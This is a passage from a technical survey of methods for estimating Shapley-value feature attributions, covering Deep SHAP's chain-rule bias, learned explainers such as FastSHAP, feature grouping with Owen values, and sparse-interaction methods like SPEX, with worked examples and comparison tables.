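| Coalitions | 10,100 | 78,400 | 5 million |
| Linear fit: operations | 100 million | 48 billion | $1.3\times10^{16}$ |
| Linear fit: matrix | 82 kB | 4.9 MB | 20 GB |
| OddSHAP fit: operations | 5 billion | 2.4 trillion | $6\times10^{17}$ |
| OddSHAP fit: matrix | 8 MB | 0.5 GB | 2 TB |

A computer that performs a trillion operations a second would need about three and a half hours for the linear fit to the large image and a week for OddSHAP's fit. Limiting the number of terms, as Fumagalli and colleagues recommend for large samples, reduces the computation but makes the surrogate less flexible.

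*Adalina*, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, avoids the large matrix. It averages contributions from the sampled coalitions, as unbiased KernelSHAP does, and learns during sampling what to subtract from $v$ to reduce the variance without changing the Shapley values. Its memory use grows in proportion to $d$, so it remains manageable with 50,176 features. The number of coalitions needed for a given total error also grows in proportion to $d$ in the worst case. With that many features and a model that outputs a probability, the bound for the version without the learning step requires about 700 million coalitions to keep the square root of the total squared error below 0.1 with 95% probability. The image game in the OddSHAP benchmark avoided these demands by dividing each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and treating each of the 16 squares as one feature.

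## Back-propagated and learned approximations for neural networks

Sampling and regression treat a neural network as a black box and repeat the estimation for each prediction. DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP instead use the network's layers, working back from the output to the features in one pass per baseline. Learned explainers such as FastSHAP train a second network in advance to predict the Shapley values, so each new explanation takes one forward pass.

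### DeepLIFT's multipliers

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a baseline, and compares the two activations of every unit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, require the contributions to a unit to add up to the change in its activation. The *multiplier* from $x$ to $t$ is the contribution per unit of change in $x$:

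$$m_{x\to t}=\frac{C_{x\to t}}{\Delta x}.$$

Here $C_{x\to t}$ is the contribution of $x$ to $t$, and $\Delta x$ is the change in $x$ from the baseline to the input. A multiplier resembles a slope, but it covers the whole change instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also combine across layers as derivatives do. If $x_i$ affects $z$ through the units $y_j$, then

$$m_{x_i\to z}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to y_j}\,m_{y_j\to z}.$$

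One backward pass therefore gives the multipliers for all features, and multiplying each by $\Delta x_i$ gives the attributions.

In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For an activation function with one input $h$ and one output $y$, the *Rescale rule* uses $\Delta y/\Delta h$ as the multiplier. This avoids the saturation problem, because $\Delta y$ can be large even where the slope is zero. It also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. For $\max(0, x-10)$ with a baseline of 0, multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0 when $x$ is just below 10 and slightly more than 10 when $x$ is just above it. The Rescale attribution rises continuously from 0 as $x$ passes 10.

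The Rescale rule can miss interactions. A network can compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$ as $x_1-\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$. At (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, the hidden unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 4, so its multiplier is 1. The rule therefore assigns 5 − 5 = 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, as integrated gradients does, but the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

The *RevealCancel rule* corrects this by separating the positive and negative contributions to $h$, with totals $\Delta h^+$ and $\Delta h^-$. If $g$ is the activation function and $h_0$ its input at the baseline, the positive contributions receive

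$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\bigl[g(h_0+\Delta h^+)-g(h_0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(h_0+\Delta h^++\Delta h^-)-g(h_0+\Delta h^-)\bigr],$$

and the negative ones receive the rest of $\Delta y$. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive total and the negative total. In the example, the totals are 5 and −1, so the positive side gets (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 and the negative side gets −0.5. Subtracting the hidden unit's output from $x_1$ gives the features 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 and 0.5, the exact Shapley values.

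Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on a network that detects whether an artificial DNA sequence contains both of two short patterns. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive credit. RevealCancel fixed this when applied to the fully connected layer, but applying it to the convolutional layers as well made the attributions noisier.

With more than two inputs, RevealCancel generally doesn't give exact Shapley values even for a single unit, because each side may contain several features. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that RevealCancel divides the interactions within each side by the same rule as integrated gradients.

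### Deep SHAP and the bias of the chain rule

Deep SHAP treats DeepLIFT as a way of combining exact Shapley values for small parts of a network. Shapley values are quick to compute for linear layers, activation functions with one input and the maximum function. Deep SHAP computes them for each component, converts them into multipliers and chains these backwards as if the network were linear between components. It repeats this for each baseline in the background and averages the results. Passing nonlinear attributions back linearly is an approximation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper, but it is fast and preserves completeness.

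The bias appears even in a single unit, such as $\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-1)$ evaluated at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The weighted sum rises from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 2/3. The first feature adds 2 to the sum and the second adds 1, so their attributions are 4/3 and 2/3.

The Shapley values depend on the output for each coalition. The first feature alone raises the weighted sum to 1, so the output is 1. The second alone raises it only to 0, so the output stays at 0. The first feature therefore contributes 1 if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, an average of 3/2, while the second contributes 0 or 1, an average of 1/2. The Rescale rule does not capture this effect of order because it attributes the activation function's whole change to the weighted sum, then divides it between the features. Both features raise the weighted sum, so RevealCancel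 gives the same answer as Rescale.

The gradient path also gives (4/3, 2/3), because the unit becomes active a third of the way along and its slopes are 2 and 1 for the remaining two thirds. This agreement holds for any activation function applied to a weighted sum of the features. The sum changes at a constant rate along the path, so the average slope of the activation function is $\Delta y/\Delta h$. By linearity, the agreement extends to any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, so for such a network Deep SHAP with the Rescale rule gives the same attributions that GradientSHAP converges to with the same background.

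In deeper networks, a unit's input may change at a varying rate along the path or reverse direction. Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes of successive layers at each point on the path and averages the products. The Rescale rule first calculates an overall slope for each unit from its two endpoints, then multiplies these slopes. The results can differ, as the last two rows show. In the table, $r(h)$ means $\max(0,h)$ and every baseline is zero.

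| Network | Input | Rescale | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r(2x_1+x_2-1)$ | (1, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) | (4/3, 2/3) | (3/2, 1/2) |
| $r(x_1-x_2-2)$ | (6, 2) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| $r(r(x_1-2)-x_2)$ | (6, 2) | (4, −2) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| $r(r(2x_1-1)+x_2-1)$ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The second and third networks compute the same output whenever $x_2$ isn't negative, but the third has an extra layer. The input to its outer unit is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the end of the integrated gradients path, so the Rescale rule gives that unit a slope of 1, even though the unit is off for the first half of the path. Deep SHAP's attributions can therefore depend on how a network computes its output, while integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values depend only on the function it computes. In the last network, the Rescale rule happens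 to match the Shapley values and integrated gradients don't, so neither method is always closer to them.

Averaging over more baselines reduces the random error from sampling the background, but not the bias of the chain rule. Better rules can reduce that bias. Chen and colleagues tested a modified version of RevealCancel on a single unit that added four inputs and a constant of 100. Over 100 random inputs, the modified version came much closer to the exact Shapley values than the Rescale rule did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel.

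Deep SHAP can also explain a neural network whose outputs feed into a tree ensemble. GradientSHAP cannot, because the trees have no useful gradients. Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for the inputs to the trees, and the Rescale rule passes them back through the network. On simulated data with 60 features, Deep SHAP ranked the features slightly better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. The researchers suspect that sampling noise made KernelSHAP's ranking worse. The test scored only the ranking, so it doesn't show that Deep SHAP's attributions were closer to the Shapley values.

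### Propagating distributions and restricting the network

DASP, which Marco Ancona, Cengiz Öztireli and Markus Gross introduced in 2019, sends probability distributions through the network instead of single activations. If many features feed a unit, its total input from a random coalition of a given size is roughly normal, so DASP describes it by a mean and a variance. It estimates the expected output with and without each feature at different coalition sizes, then averages the differences. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that this takes many more model evaluations than Deep SHAP. Covering every size for every feature takes on the order of $d^2$ passes for $d$ features, or 10,000 for 100 features. DASP is biased because it treats the distributions as normal and ignores correlations between units.

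ShapNets, which Rui Wang, Xiaoqian Wang and David Inouye introduced in 2021, make Shapley values easier to compute by building the network from modules with few inputs each. A module with three inputs has only eight coalitions, so evaluating them all takes little computation. If the output is a sum of such modules, adding up their Shapley values gives the network's exact Shapley values for a given baseline. Stacking several layers of modules makes the network more flexible, but the values passed between layers are then generally only approximate for the whole network.

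A ShapNet can't explain an existing network of another kind, so the user has to train a new model and may lose accuracy. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) similarly objects that network-specific methods need careful design and sometimes special modules or training.

### FastSHAP

FastSHAP works with any type of model. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a second network, the *explainer*, to output all $d$ attributions for an input $x$ and a class $y$. Training it on exact Shapley values would be too expensive, so they use the regression behind KernelSHAP as the training objective:

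$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is the explainer's weights, and the probability of drawing a coalition $S$ is proportional to its Shapley kernel weight. KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for each input, while FastSHAP trains one function to give good coefficients for all inputs. For each input, the best coefficients that satisfy completeness are the Shapley values. A sufficiently flexible explainer would therefore give exact values with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

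On tabular data, FastSHAP samples only 32 to 64 coalitions per input at each training step. That is too few for KernelSHAP to determine the coefficients for the bankruptcy dataset, which has 96 features. FastSHAP can still learn from so few coalitions because similar inputs have similar Shapley values, so its explainer can combine information across inputs.

The explainer's raw outputs generally don't satisfy completeness. FastSHAP divides the gap equally among the features, as in the correction for separate permutation estimates:

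$$\phi_i \;\leftarrow\; \phi_i+\frac1d\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j\Bigr).$$

The correction works best when applied both during and after training. On census data with 12 features, the mean Euclidean distance from the reference values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 with it applied only after training, and 0.023 with it applied both during and after training.

Each training step also needs coalition values. Averaging over a background would take many model evaluations per coalition, so by default FastSHAP first trains a *masked model*, which predicts the original model's output from an input with some features hidden. Jethani and colleagues call this a surrogate, but the surrogates in the previous section approximate the value function for one input. Training penalises differences between the masked model's class probabilities and those of the original model on the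 full input. A perfect masked model would output $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, so FastSHAP estimates conditional Shapley values by default. Errors in the masked model make the explainer learn the Shapley values of a slightly different game, and training the explainer for longer doesn't correct this.

Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with sampling methods on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. On every dataset, sampling needed at least 200 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. On three of them, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations, and paired permutation sampling needed 200 to 500. On the fourth, FastSHAP reduced evaluations by a similar amount with marginal and baseline value functions. These results show that FastSHAP is much faster but only moderately accurate, since a user who can run a few thousand evaluations for one prediction will get a better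 estimate from sampling.

For images, "FastSHAP: Real-Time Shapley Value Estimation" divided each picture into a 14 by 14 grid and explained the 196 squares. It had no reference Shapley values, so it measured how classification accuracy changed as it removed the highest-ranked squares or kept only those. FastSHAP did best in the removal test, while KernelSHAP with the same masked model did best in the test that kept only the highest-ranked squares. With only a quarter of the training images from one dataset, FastSHAP still beat most of the other methods.

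### Vision transformers

Transformers can leave out features without needing replacement values. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them, so blocking attention to a patch removes it. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that blocking attention alone worked well with up to about a quarter of the patches missing. With more missing, the predictions became increasingly unreliable unless the model was first fine-tuned on randomly masked images.

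Their explainer is another vision transformer, which they fine-tuned from an existing model because training from scratch worked less well. With 196 patches, KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model evaluations to match the explainer's accuracy, compared with at most 2,000 to match FastSHAP on the tabular datasets.

Covert and colleagues also proved a bound on the explainer's error. If $L^*$ is the loss that the exact Shapley values would achieve, an explainer that satisfies completeness has

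$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert_2\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(L-L^*)},$$

where $H_{d-1}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}$. For 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is about 5.85, so an excess loss of 0.0001 would keep the average distance below 0.035. In practice, $L^*$ is unknown. It is greater than zero unless the game is additive, so a high training loss may come from interactions in the game instead of a poor explainer. The bound also applies only to the average over the data distribution, so the error for a particular image could be much larger.

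### Training on noisy labels

An explainer can also learn directly from estimated Shapley values, and the estimates don't have to be accurate. Suppose $\hat\phi_i$ is an unbiased estimate of a feature's Shapley value and the explainer predicts $g_i$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g_i-\hat\phi_i)^2\bigr]=(g_i-\phi_i)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i).$$

The variance doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is still the exact Shapley value. In the permutation-sampling example, the first feature contributed either 0 or 4, depending on the ordering, and predicting 2, its Shapley value, gives the smallest expected squared error. One random ordering per input can therefore provide usable labels, although noisier labels require more training examples.

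Bias in the labels doesn't average out in the same way. An explainer trained on GradientSHAP labels would learn expected gradients, and one trained on Deep SHAP labels would learn the errors of the chain rule.

### OperatorSHAP

A FastSHAP explainer has a fixed set of features, which is a problem for physical simulations whose measurement points vary from case to case. OperatorSHAP, by Stiller and colleagues, replaces the explainer with a neural operator that outputs an attribution density over space. Integrating the density over a region gives that region's attribution. OperatorSHAP uses FastSHAP's training loss, but its completeness correction divides the gap among regions in proportion to their area. An extra input marks the point whose prediction the user wants to explain.

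The table shows median relative errors against the same reference values as in the earlier comparison with integrated gradients. KernelSHAP used 1,024 evaluations for 64 and 256 players, and 2,048 for 1,024 players. Each simulation used one trained explainer for all the grids.

| Simulation | Players | OperatorSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation | 64 | 0.100 | 0.049 |
| | 256 | 0.195 | 0.317 |
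| | 1,024 | 0.480 | 28.1 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.093 | 0.258 |
| | 256 | 0.311 | 0.482 |
| | 1,024 | 0.527 | 9.20 |
| Flow past a cylinder | 64 | 0.315 | 0.130 |

KernelSHAP fails with 1,024 players because 2,048 coalitions barely determine the regression's 1,023 free coefficients. OperatorSHAP's errors of about 50% look good by comparison but are still large. On the shallow-water simulation with 1,024 players, RegressionMSR had a lower error (0.416) with the same number of evaluations as KernelSHAP.

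OperatorSHAP was much more accurate than integrated gradients for shallow water with 64 players, but less accurate for the Burgers equation on every grid. It also works when the output is a yes-or-no decision, because it doesn't need gradients of the model it explains. With 64 players, its error on these decisions was 0.160 for the Burgers equation and 0.125 for shallow water.

### When training pays for itself

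Jethani and colleagues' timings can be used to calculate when FastSHAP takes less total time than other methods. On one graphics processor, training took 694 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 146 minutes for Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP with the masked model took 460 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so FastSHAP saves about 0.46 minutes per image and makes up for its training time after 694/0.46, or about 1,500 images. The table gives the number of explanations needed to make up for the training time when FastSHAP is compared with different methods.

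| Alternative | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with the masked model | 1,500 | 250 |
| Deep SHAP | 130,000 | 25,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 800,000 | 170,000 |

KernelSHAP also needs a trained masked model in this comparison. If FastSHAP's reported training time includes the masked model, counting that time for both methods reduces the first row to about 720 and 125. Deep SHAP and integrated gradients are so fast that FastSHAP may never save enough time over them to make up for its training. Saving time is then a poor reason to train an explainer, but a user might still prefer FastSHAP because it aims to estimate the Shapley values themselves.

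These calculations don't require the methods to be equally accurate. Stiller and colleagues compared OperatorSHAP with sampling and regression methods at matched error, and found that it broke even after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, measured in model evaluations rather than time. Training used 256 coalitions for each of 4,220 inputs in every pass through the data, so the maximum of 300 passes takes about 324 million evaluations. They acknowledge that few users outside industry need so many explanations from an unchanged model. If the model changes, the explainer has to be trained again, although an existing explainer may be a good starting point.

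Deep SHAP doesn't require training an explainer, so it works immediately on a new network, but using more baselines doesn't remove its chain-rule bias. A learned explainer's objective has no such bias, and more data, a larger network or longer training can reduce its error. Once trained, however, it gives the same attributions each time for a given input, with no indication of their accuracy. Its error may also be much larger on inputs unlike its training data, such as scans from a new hospital's equipment. The tests of FastSHAP and the vision-transformer explainer used held-out cases from the same datasets, so they don't show how large this error could be.

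For an important prediction, a user can treat the fast attributions as a linear surrogate and apply the correction that RegressionMSR uses for its trees. If the sampling method is unbiased, the corrected estimate is too, whether the attributions came from Deep SHAP or a learned explainer. However, the correction takes many model evaluations, so the explanation is no longer fast to compute.

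## Reducing the number of features to be credited

Sampling and regression require more model evaluations as the number of features grows, so an analyst can save computation by first making the problem smaller. The main options are to merge features into groups, restrict the orders in which features are added, ignore interactions between distant features, or assume that only a few interactions matter. Each of these can change the answer even if the smaller problem is solved exactly, so the analyst has to consider both the error in solving the smaller problem and the difference between its exact solution and the Shapley values of the original features.

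### Superpixels, patches and words

Dividing a 224 by 224 image into a 4 by 4 grid reduces the features from 50,176 pixels to 16 square patches. At 10,000 evaluations a second, a model can evaluate all 65,536 coalitions of these patches in about seven seconds. A finer division soon makes exact computation infeasible again. Fifty regions have about $10^{15}$ coalitions, which would take around 3,600 years, so we have to use sampling or regression.

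A grid can cut through an object. *Superpixels* follow the picture more closely, because a segmentation algorithm forms them from neighbouring pixels that look alike. In text, the groups can be words, sentences or paragraphs. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) treated each sentence as one feature when they explained answers based on several Wikipedia articles. For a photograph of a dog with a basketball, they used a 6 by 8 grid and blurred the absent cells.

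Grouping features can change how much total credit they get. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added last gets all the credit, so averaging over all orderings gives each a Shapley value of 1/3. If we merge the first two features, only the pair and the third feature remain to be credited. Each is added last in half the orderings, so the pair gets 1/2, although its members' original values add up to 2/3. Both calculations are exact, so the difference comes from the grouping rather than estimation error.

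Shapley values split each interaction equally among the players involved. When features are credited individually, a group's share of an interaction therefore depends on how many of its members take part, but a merged group counts as only one player. Merging leaves the group totals unchanged if each interaction involves the same number of features from every group it touches, which is always true of interactions between two features. But if an interaction needs 99 pixels from one superpixel and one pixel from another, merging reduces the first superpixel's share from 0.99 to 0.5.

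Grouped attributions may be more useful to someone who wants to compare the dog with the ball, because each counts once, whatever its size. However, the result depends on the segmentation, so splitting the ball into two superpixels can change its total. A group's attribution can also be close to zero because large positive and negative contributions inside it cancel.

Gradient-path attributions don't depend on the grouping in this way. Integrated gradients moves all the features from the baseline to the input at the same rate, so the members of a group already move together. By the chain rule, the output's slope with respect to their shared position is the sum of their individual slopes, and the group's attribution is the sum of its members' attributions. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, each feature gets 1/3, and the merged pair gets

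$$\int_0^1 2t\cdot t\,dt=\frac23 .$$

Averaging over baselines preserves these sums, so expected gradients have the same property. A user can run GradientSHAP once on the pixels and add up the results over any regions, including regions chosen after the run. But the sum doesn't estimate the region's Shapley value in the grouped game. In this example the sum converges to 2/3, while the Shapley value is 1/2.

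### Owen values and the Partition explainer

The *Owen value* gives credit to individual features but requires all the members of one group to arrive before any member of the next. The groups arrive in random order, as do the members within each group. A group's total is its Shapley value in the grouped game, so in the three-feature example the pair gets 1/2 and each of its members gets 1/4. Guillermo Owen developed both this value and the multilinear extension, but they are separate ideas, as Liu and colleagues point out in their paper on Owen sampling.

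The Partition explainer in the SHAP package applies the same restriction at every level of a tree. The tree divides the features into two groups, then each group into two smaller ones, and so on down to single features. The SHAP documentation calls the results Owen values. A contributor on GitHub objected that the correct name is the *Winter value*, which extends the Owen value to several levels.

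For example, let $f=12x_1x_2x_3+4x_3x_4$ at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The output is 16. Suppose the tree first separates features 1 and 2 from features 3 and 4.

At the top split, the pair {1, 2} contributes 0 if it arrives first and 12 if it arrives second, so it gets 6. The pair {3, 4} contributes 4 or 16, so it gets 10. We then divide each pair's credit between its members, once with the other pair absent and once with it present:

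| Feature | Other pair absent | Other pair present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This calculation uses 12 of the 16 coalitions. It omits the four that contain exactly one feature from each pair, such as {1, 3}.

The attributions add up to 16 for any tree, but the individual values depend on which features the tree pairs together:

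| Tree | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley values) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Features 1 and 2 have identical roles in the model, but two of the trees give them different attributions. Feature 4 gets the same attribution from every tree because it only interacts with one other feature and has no effect on its own. Averaging the attributions over the three trees gives the Shapley values, since assigning the features to the tree at random makes every order equally likely.

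According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* page, exact values for a balanced tree take $O(d^2)$ time instead of $O(2^d)$. This is because a path from the root to a feature passes through about $\log_2 d$ splits. At each split, the other branch is either wholly present or wholly absent, so each of the $d$ features has $2^{\log_2 d}=d$ possible contexts. The calculation needs about 699,000 different coalitions for 1,024 features and about 1.7 billion for 50,176 pixels, which would take two days at 10,000 evaluations a second. A very unbalanced tree, which splits off one feature at a time, still needs all $2^d$ coalitions.

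If the number of evaluations is limited, the explainer may stop before it reaches single features. In the example, four evaluations are enough to give 6 to {1, 2} and 10 to {3, 4}, but not to divide the credit within each pair. SHAP's *Partition explainer* page describes this as suitable for text and images, where a continuous passage or region can sensibly share credit, but potentially undesirable for tables. It also notes that the package's exact, permutation and partition explainers give the same answer if they use the same tree and have unlimited evaluations. More evaluations therefore remove the estimation error, but the attributions still depend on the tree.

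The choice of tree therefore helps define what the attributions measure. For tables, the package usually builds the tree by hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar features first. For images, Liu and colleagues mention O-Shap, which builds the tree from meaningful regions of the picture. A flat tree, with every feature directly below the root, doesn't restrict the order of the features. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* includes a check that this case reproduces the exact Shapley values.

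### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

A model may combine neighbouring words or pixels more strongly than distant ones. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to reduce the number of coalitions for each feature. It places words on a line and pixels on a grid, and defines a feature's neighbourhood as all features within $k$ steps of it.

*L-Shapley*, where L stands for local, computes a feature's exact Shapley value in the game restricted to its neighbourhood, with everything outside treated as absent. If the features form a line, like words in a text, and each neighbourhood extends $k$ features to either side, this takes about $2^{2k}d$ evaluations for all $d$ features. A 300-word review therefore needs about 1,200 evaluations when $k = 1$ and about 307,000 when $k = 5$.

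L-Shapley misses interactions that extend beyond the neighbourhood, so it doesn't guarantee completeness. Suppose the output is 1 only when three consecutive words are all present, and $k=1$. Only the middle word has both others in its neighbourhood, so it gets its correct value of 1/3 while the other two get 0. The attributions then add up to 1/3 instead of 1.

*C-Shapley*, where C stands for connected, also leaves out coalitions with gaps. In the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", L-Shapley with a large enough neighbourhood measures the effect of "not" in the odd fragment "It not heartwarming". C-Shapley instead relies on unbroken phrases such as "not heartwarming". A phrase $U$ that contains word $i$ has the weight

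$$\frac{2}{|U|\,(|U|+1)\,(|U|+2)} .$$

Away from the ends of the text, C-Shapley weights each phrase containing word $i$ by the probability that, in a random order, the rest of the phrase comes before word $i$ and the words immediately before and after the phrase come later than word $i$. With five neighbours on each side, a word belongs to only 36 phrases, compared with the 1,024 coalitions of its neighbours that L-Shapley uses. If separate phrases have additive effects and the neighbourhood covers the whole text, C-Shapley equals the *Myerson value*, a version of the Shapley value for players who can cooperate only through links in a network.

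Chen and colleagues proved error bounds for both methods. Their value function is the expected log probability of the model's prediction given only the features in a coalition. The bounds use a measure of dependence called *absolute mutual information*,

$$I_a(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left|\log\frac{P(X,Y)}{P(X)\,P(Y)}\right|,$$

which is zero only when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

For L-Shapley, the theorem requires the neighbourhood to contain a set of features that nearly separates feature $i$ from the features outside the set. Given any selection of the other features in the set, the dependence between feature $i$ and the outside features must be at most $\varepsilon$, both with and without knowledge of the model's prediction. The average error over inputs is then at most $4\varepsilon$. For C-Shapley, the bound is $6\varepsilon$, and feature $i$ must also be nearly independent of the features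 that don't touch any given connected phrase around it, given the rest of that phrase.

These conditions are strict. "Any selection" includes the empty one, so feature $i$ must be nearly independent of distant features even when nothing else is known. Film reviews often repeat the same opinion in different places, which makes distant words dependent. In practice, $\varepsilon$ is also unknown. Finally, the bounds concern conditional values, whereas the experiments filled in absent features from a single baseline.

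Chen and colleagues allowed four model evaluations per feature. They hid the highest-ranked words in 1,000 test texts and measured how far the log odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best with a simple convolutional network on film reviews, and both L-Shapley and C-Shapley beat KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and LIME on news articles. On questions and answers from Yahoo, C-Shapley did best by a large margin, but L-Shapley did poorly. The evaluation limit let L-Shapley consider only one neighbour on each side of a word, while the recurrent network used for that task may have relied on longer phrases.

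In the image experiments, each pixel was a feature, and C-Shapley used all square patches up to 4 by 4 pixels. It outperformed KernelSHAP and permutation sampling on small pictures of digits and animals. L-Shapley wasn't included because it would have needed about 16,000 evaluations per image, even with $k=1$.

These tests compare rankings rather than distances from the Shapley values, and four evaluations per feature leave KernelSHAP with a lot of random error. L-Shapley computed by full enumeration has no random error, so all of its error comes from the restriction to a neighbourhood. It may therefore do better than KernelSHAP with few evaluations, but more evaluations improve KernelSHAP and can't improve L-Shapley at the same $k$. For large neighbourhoods, Chen and colleagues suggest sampling orders within each one, which adds random error.

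### SPEX and sparse interactions

Neighbourhoods are a poor fit for a question whose answer depends on sentences far apart in a document. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) allows interactions between any features but assumes that only a few of them matter. It writes the value function as a sum of the Fourier terms that OddSHAP also uses:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}F(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}.$$

The term for a group $T$ changes sign whenever one of the group's members is added or removed, and the coefficient $F(T)$ is the size of this effect. There are $2^d$ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small groups. Once we know the coefficients, the Shapley values follow directly:

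$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the example where all three features must be present, the coefficients for single features and for the group of three are all −1/8. Each feature therefore gets $2(1/8+1/24)=1/3$, as before. The game has eight nonzero coefficients and would still have eight if we added 997 irrelevant features.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every group. It chooses the coalitions so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and computes the total in each bin from the model's outputs. If interactions are sparse, many bins contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurements with systematically altered coalitions, which flip the coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies its group. An error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication recovers the group even if small coefficients in the same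 bin disturb the pattern. SPEX subtracts the coefficients it has found, which may isolate others, and repeats the search.

The number of evaluations SPEX needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With Kang and colleagues' main settings, SPEX takes 31,488 evaluations for 100 features and 43,008 for 1,000, which is still a lot for a large language model.

They measured *faithfulness*, which is how well each explanation predicts the model's output when random words are hidden. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average output scores 0. The table gives results for a language model that judges the sentiment of film reviews.

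| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

For the longest reviews, SPEX used only about 82 Fourier terms on average. SPEX's advantage was smaller on some other tasks. On a reading-comprehension dataset with inputs of 256 to 511 words, it scored 0.48 and LIME scored 0.43.

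Even exact Shapley values can score badly on this measure, so KernelSHAP's negative scores don't show that its estimates were far from the Shapley values. In the three-feature example, using the exact values of 1/3 as a linear prediction gives a score of −0.90, because it predicts 2/3 for every pair although the true output is 0. SPEX's higher faithfulness means it describes the value function better, but Kang and colleagues didn't measure the error of the Shapley values calculated from SPEX's coefficients.

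### ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of evaluations by adding a second assumption, that interactions are *hierarchical*. If a group of three features has a large coefficient, some of its pairs and single features usually do too. They tested this on reviews and captioned images. For each large coefficient, they removed one feature at a time from its group and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. It was, more than 80% of the time. However, they used coefficients that SPEX had recovered, so the test couldn't detect interactions SPEX had missed.

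ProxySPEX evaluates random coalitions, fits boosted trees to the results and extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split on one feature at a time and can build a large interaction from smaller ones. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients kept nearly all the faithfulness of the full set.

The ProxySPEX experiments used inputs with $d = 60$ to $512$ features and between $2d\log_2d$ and $8d\log_2d$ evaluations, which is about 7,000 to 28,000 for a 400-word review. On reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many evaluations as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. Total time fell by less, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

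### When interactions are not sparse

If there are many large coefficients, several of them share each bin and SPEX may be unable to separate them, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. ProxySPEX can fail when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. In a simulation, Butler and colleagues created ten random interactions of five features each, without any smaller interactions among the same features. Boosted trees performed poorly, probably because splitting on any one of the five features provides no information until the tree has split on the other four.

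Keeping only a fixed number of coefficients causes a separate error. Suppose the output is 1 when ten particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. This game has 1,024 nonzero coefficients of equal size, so keeping 200 discards 824. More evaluations improve the estimates of the kept coefficients but do not recover what the discarded ones contribute to the Shapley values.

ProxySPEX's trees can also have the same lasting error as any uncorrected tree surrogate. Fumagalli and colleagues avoid this error in OddSHAP by using ProxySPEX only to choose which interactions to include in the regression.

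Shapley values calculated from a fitted function add up to the difference between that function's values for the full and empty coalitions. Comparing this total with $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ can reveal some errors in the fit and takes only two evaluations of the value function. A large gap shows that the fit is poor but, as with GradientSHAP, a small gap doesn't guarantee accurate attributions.

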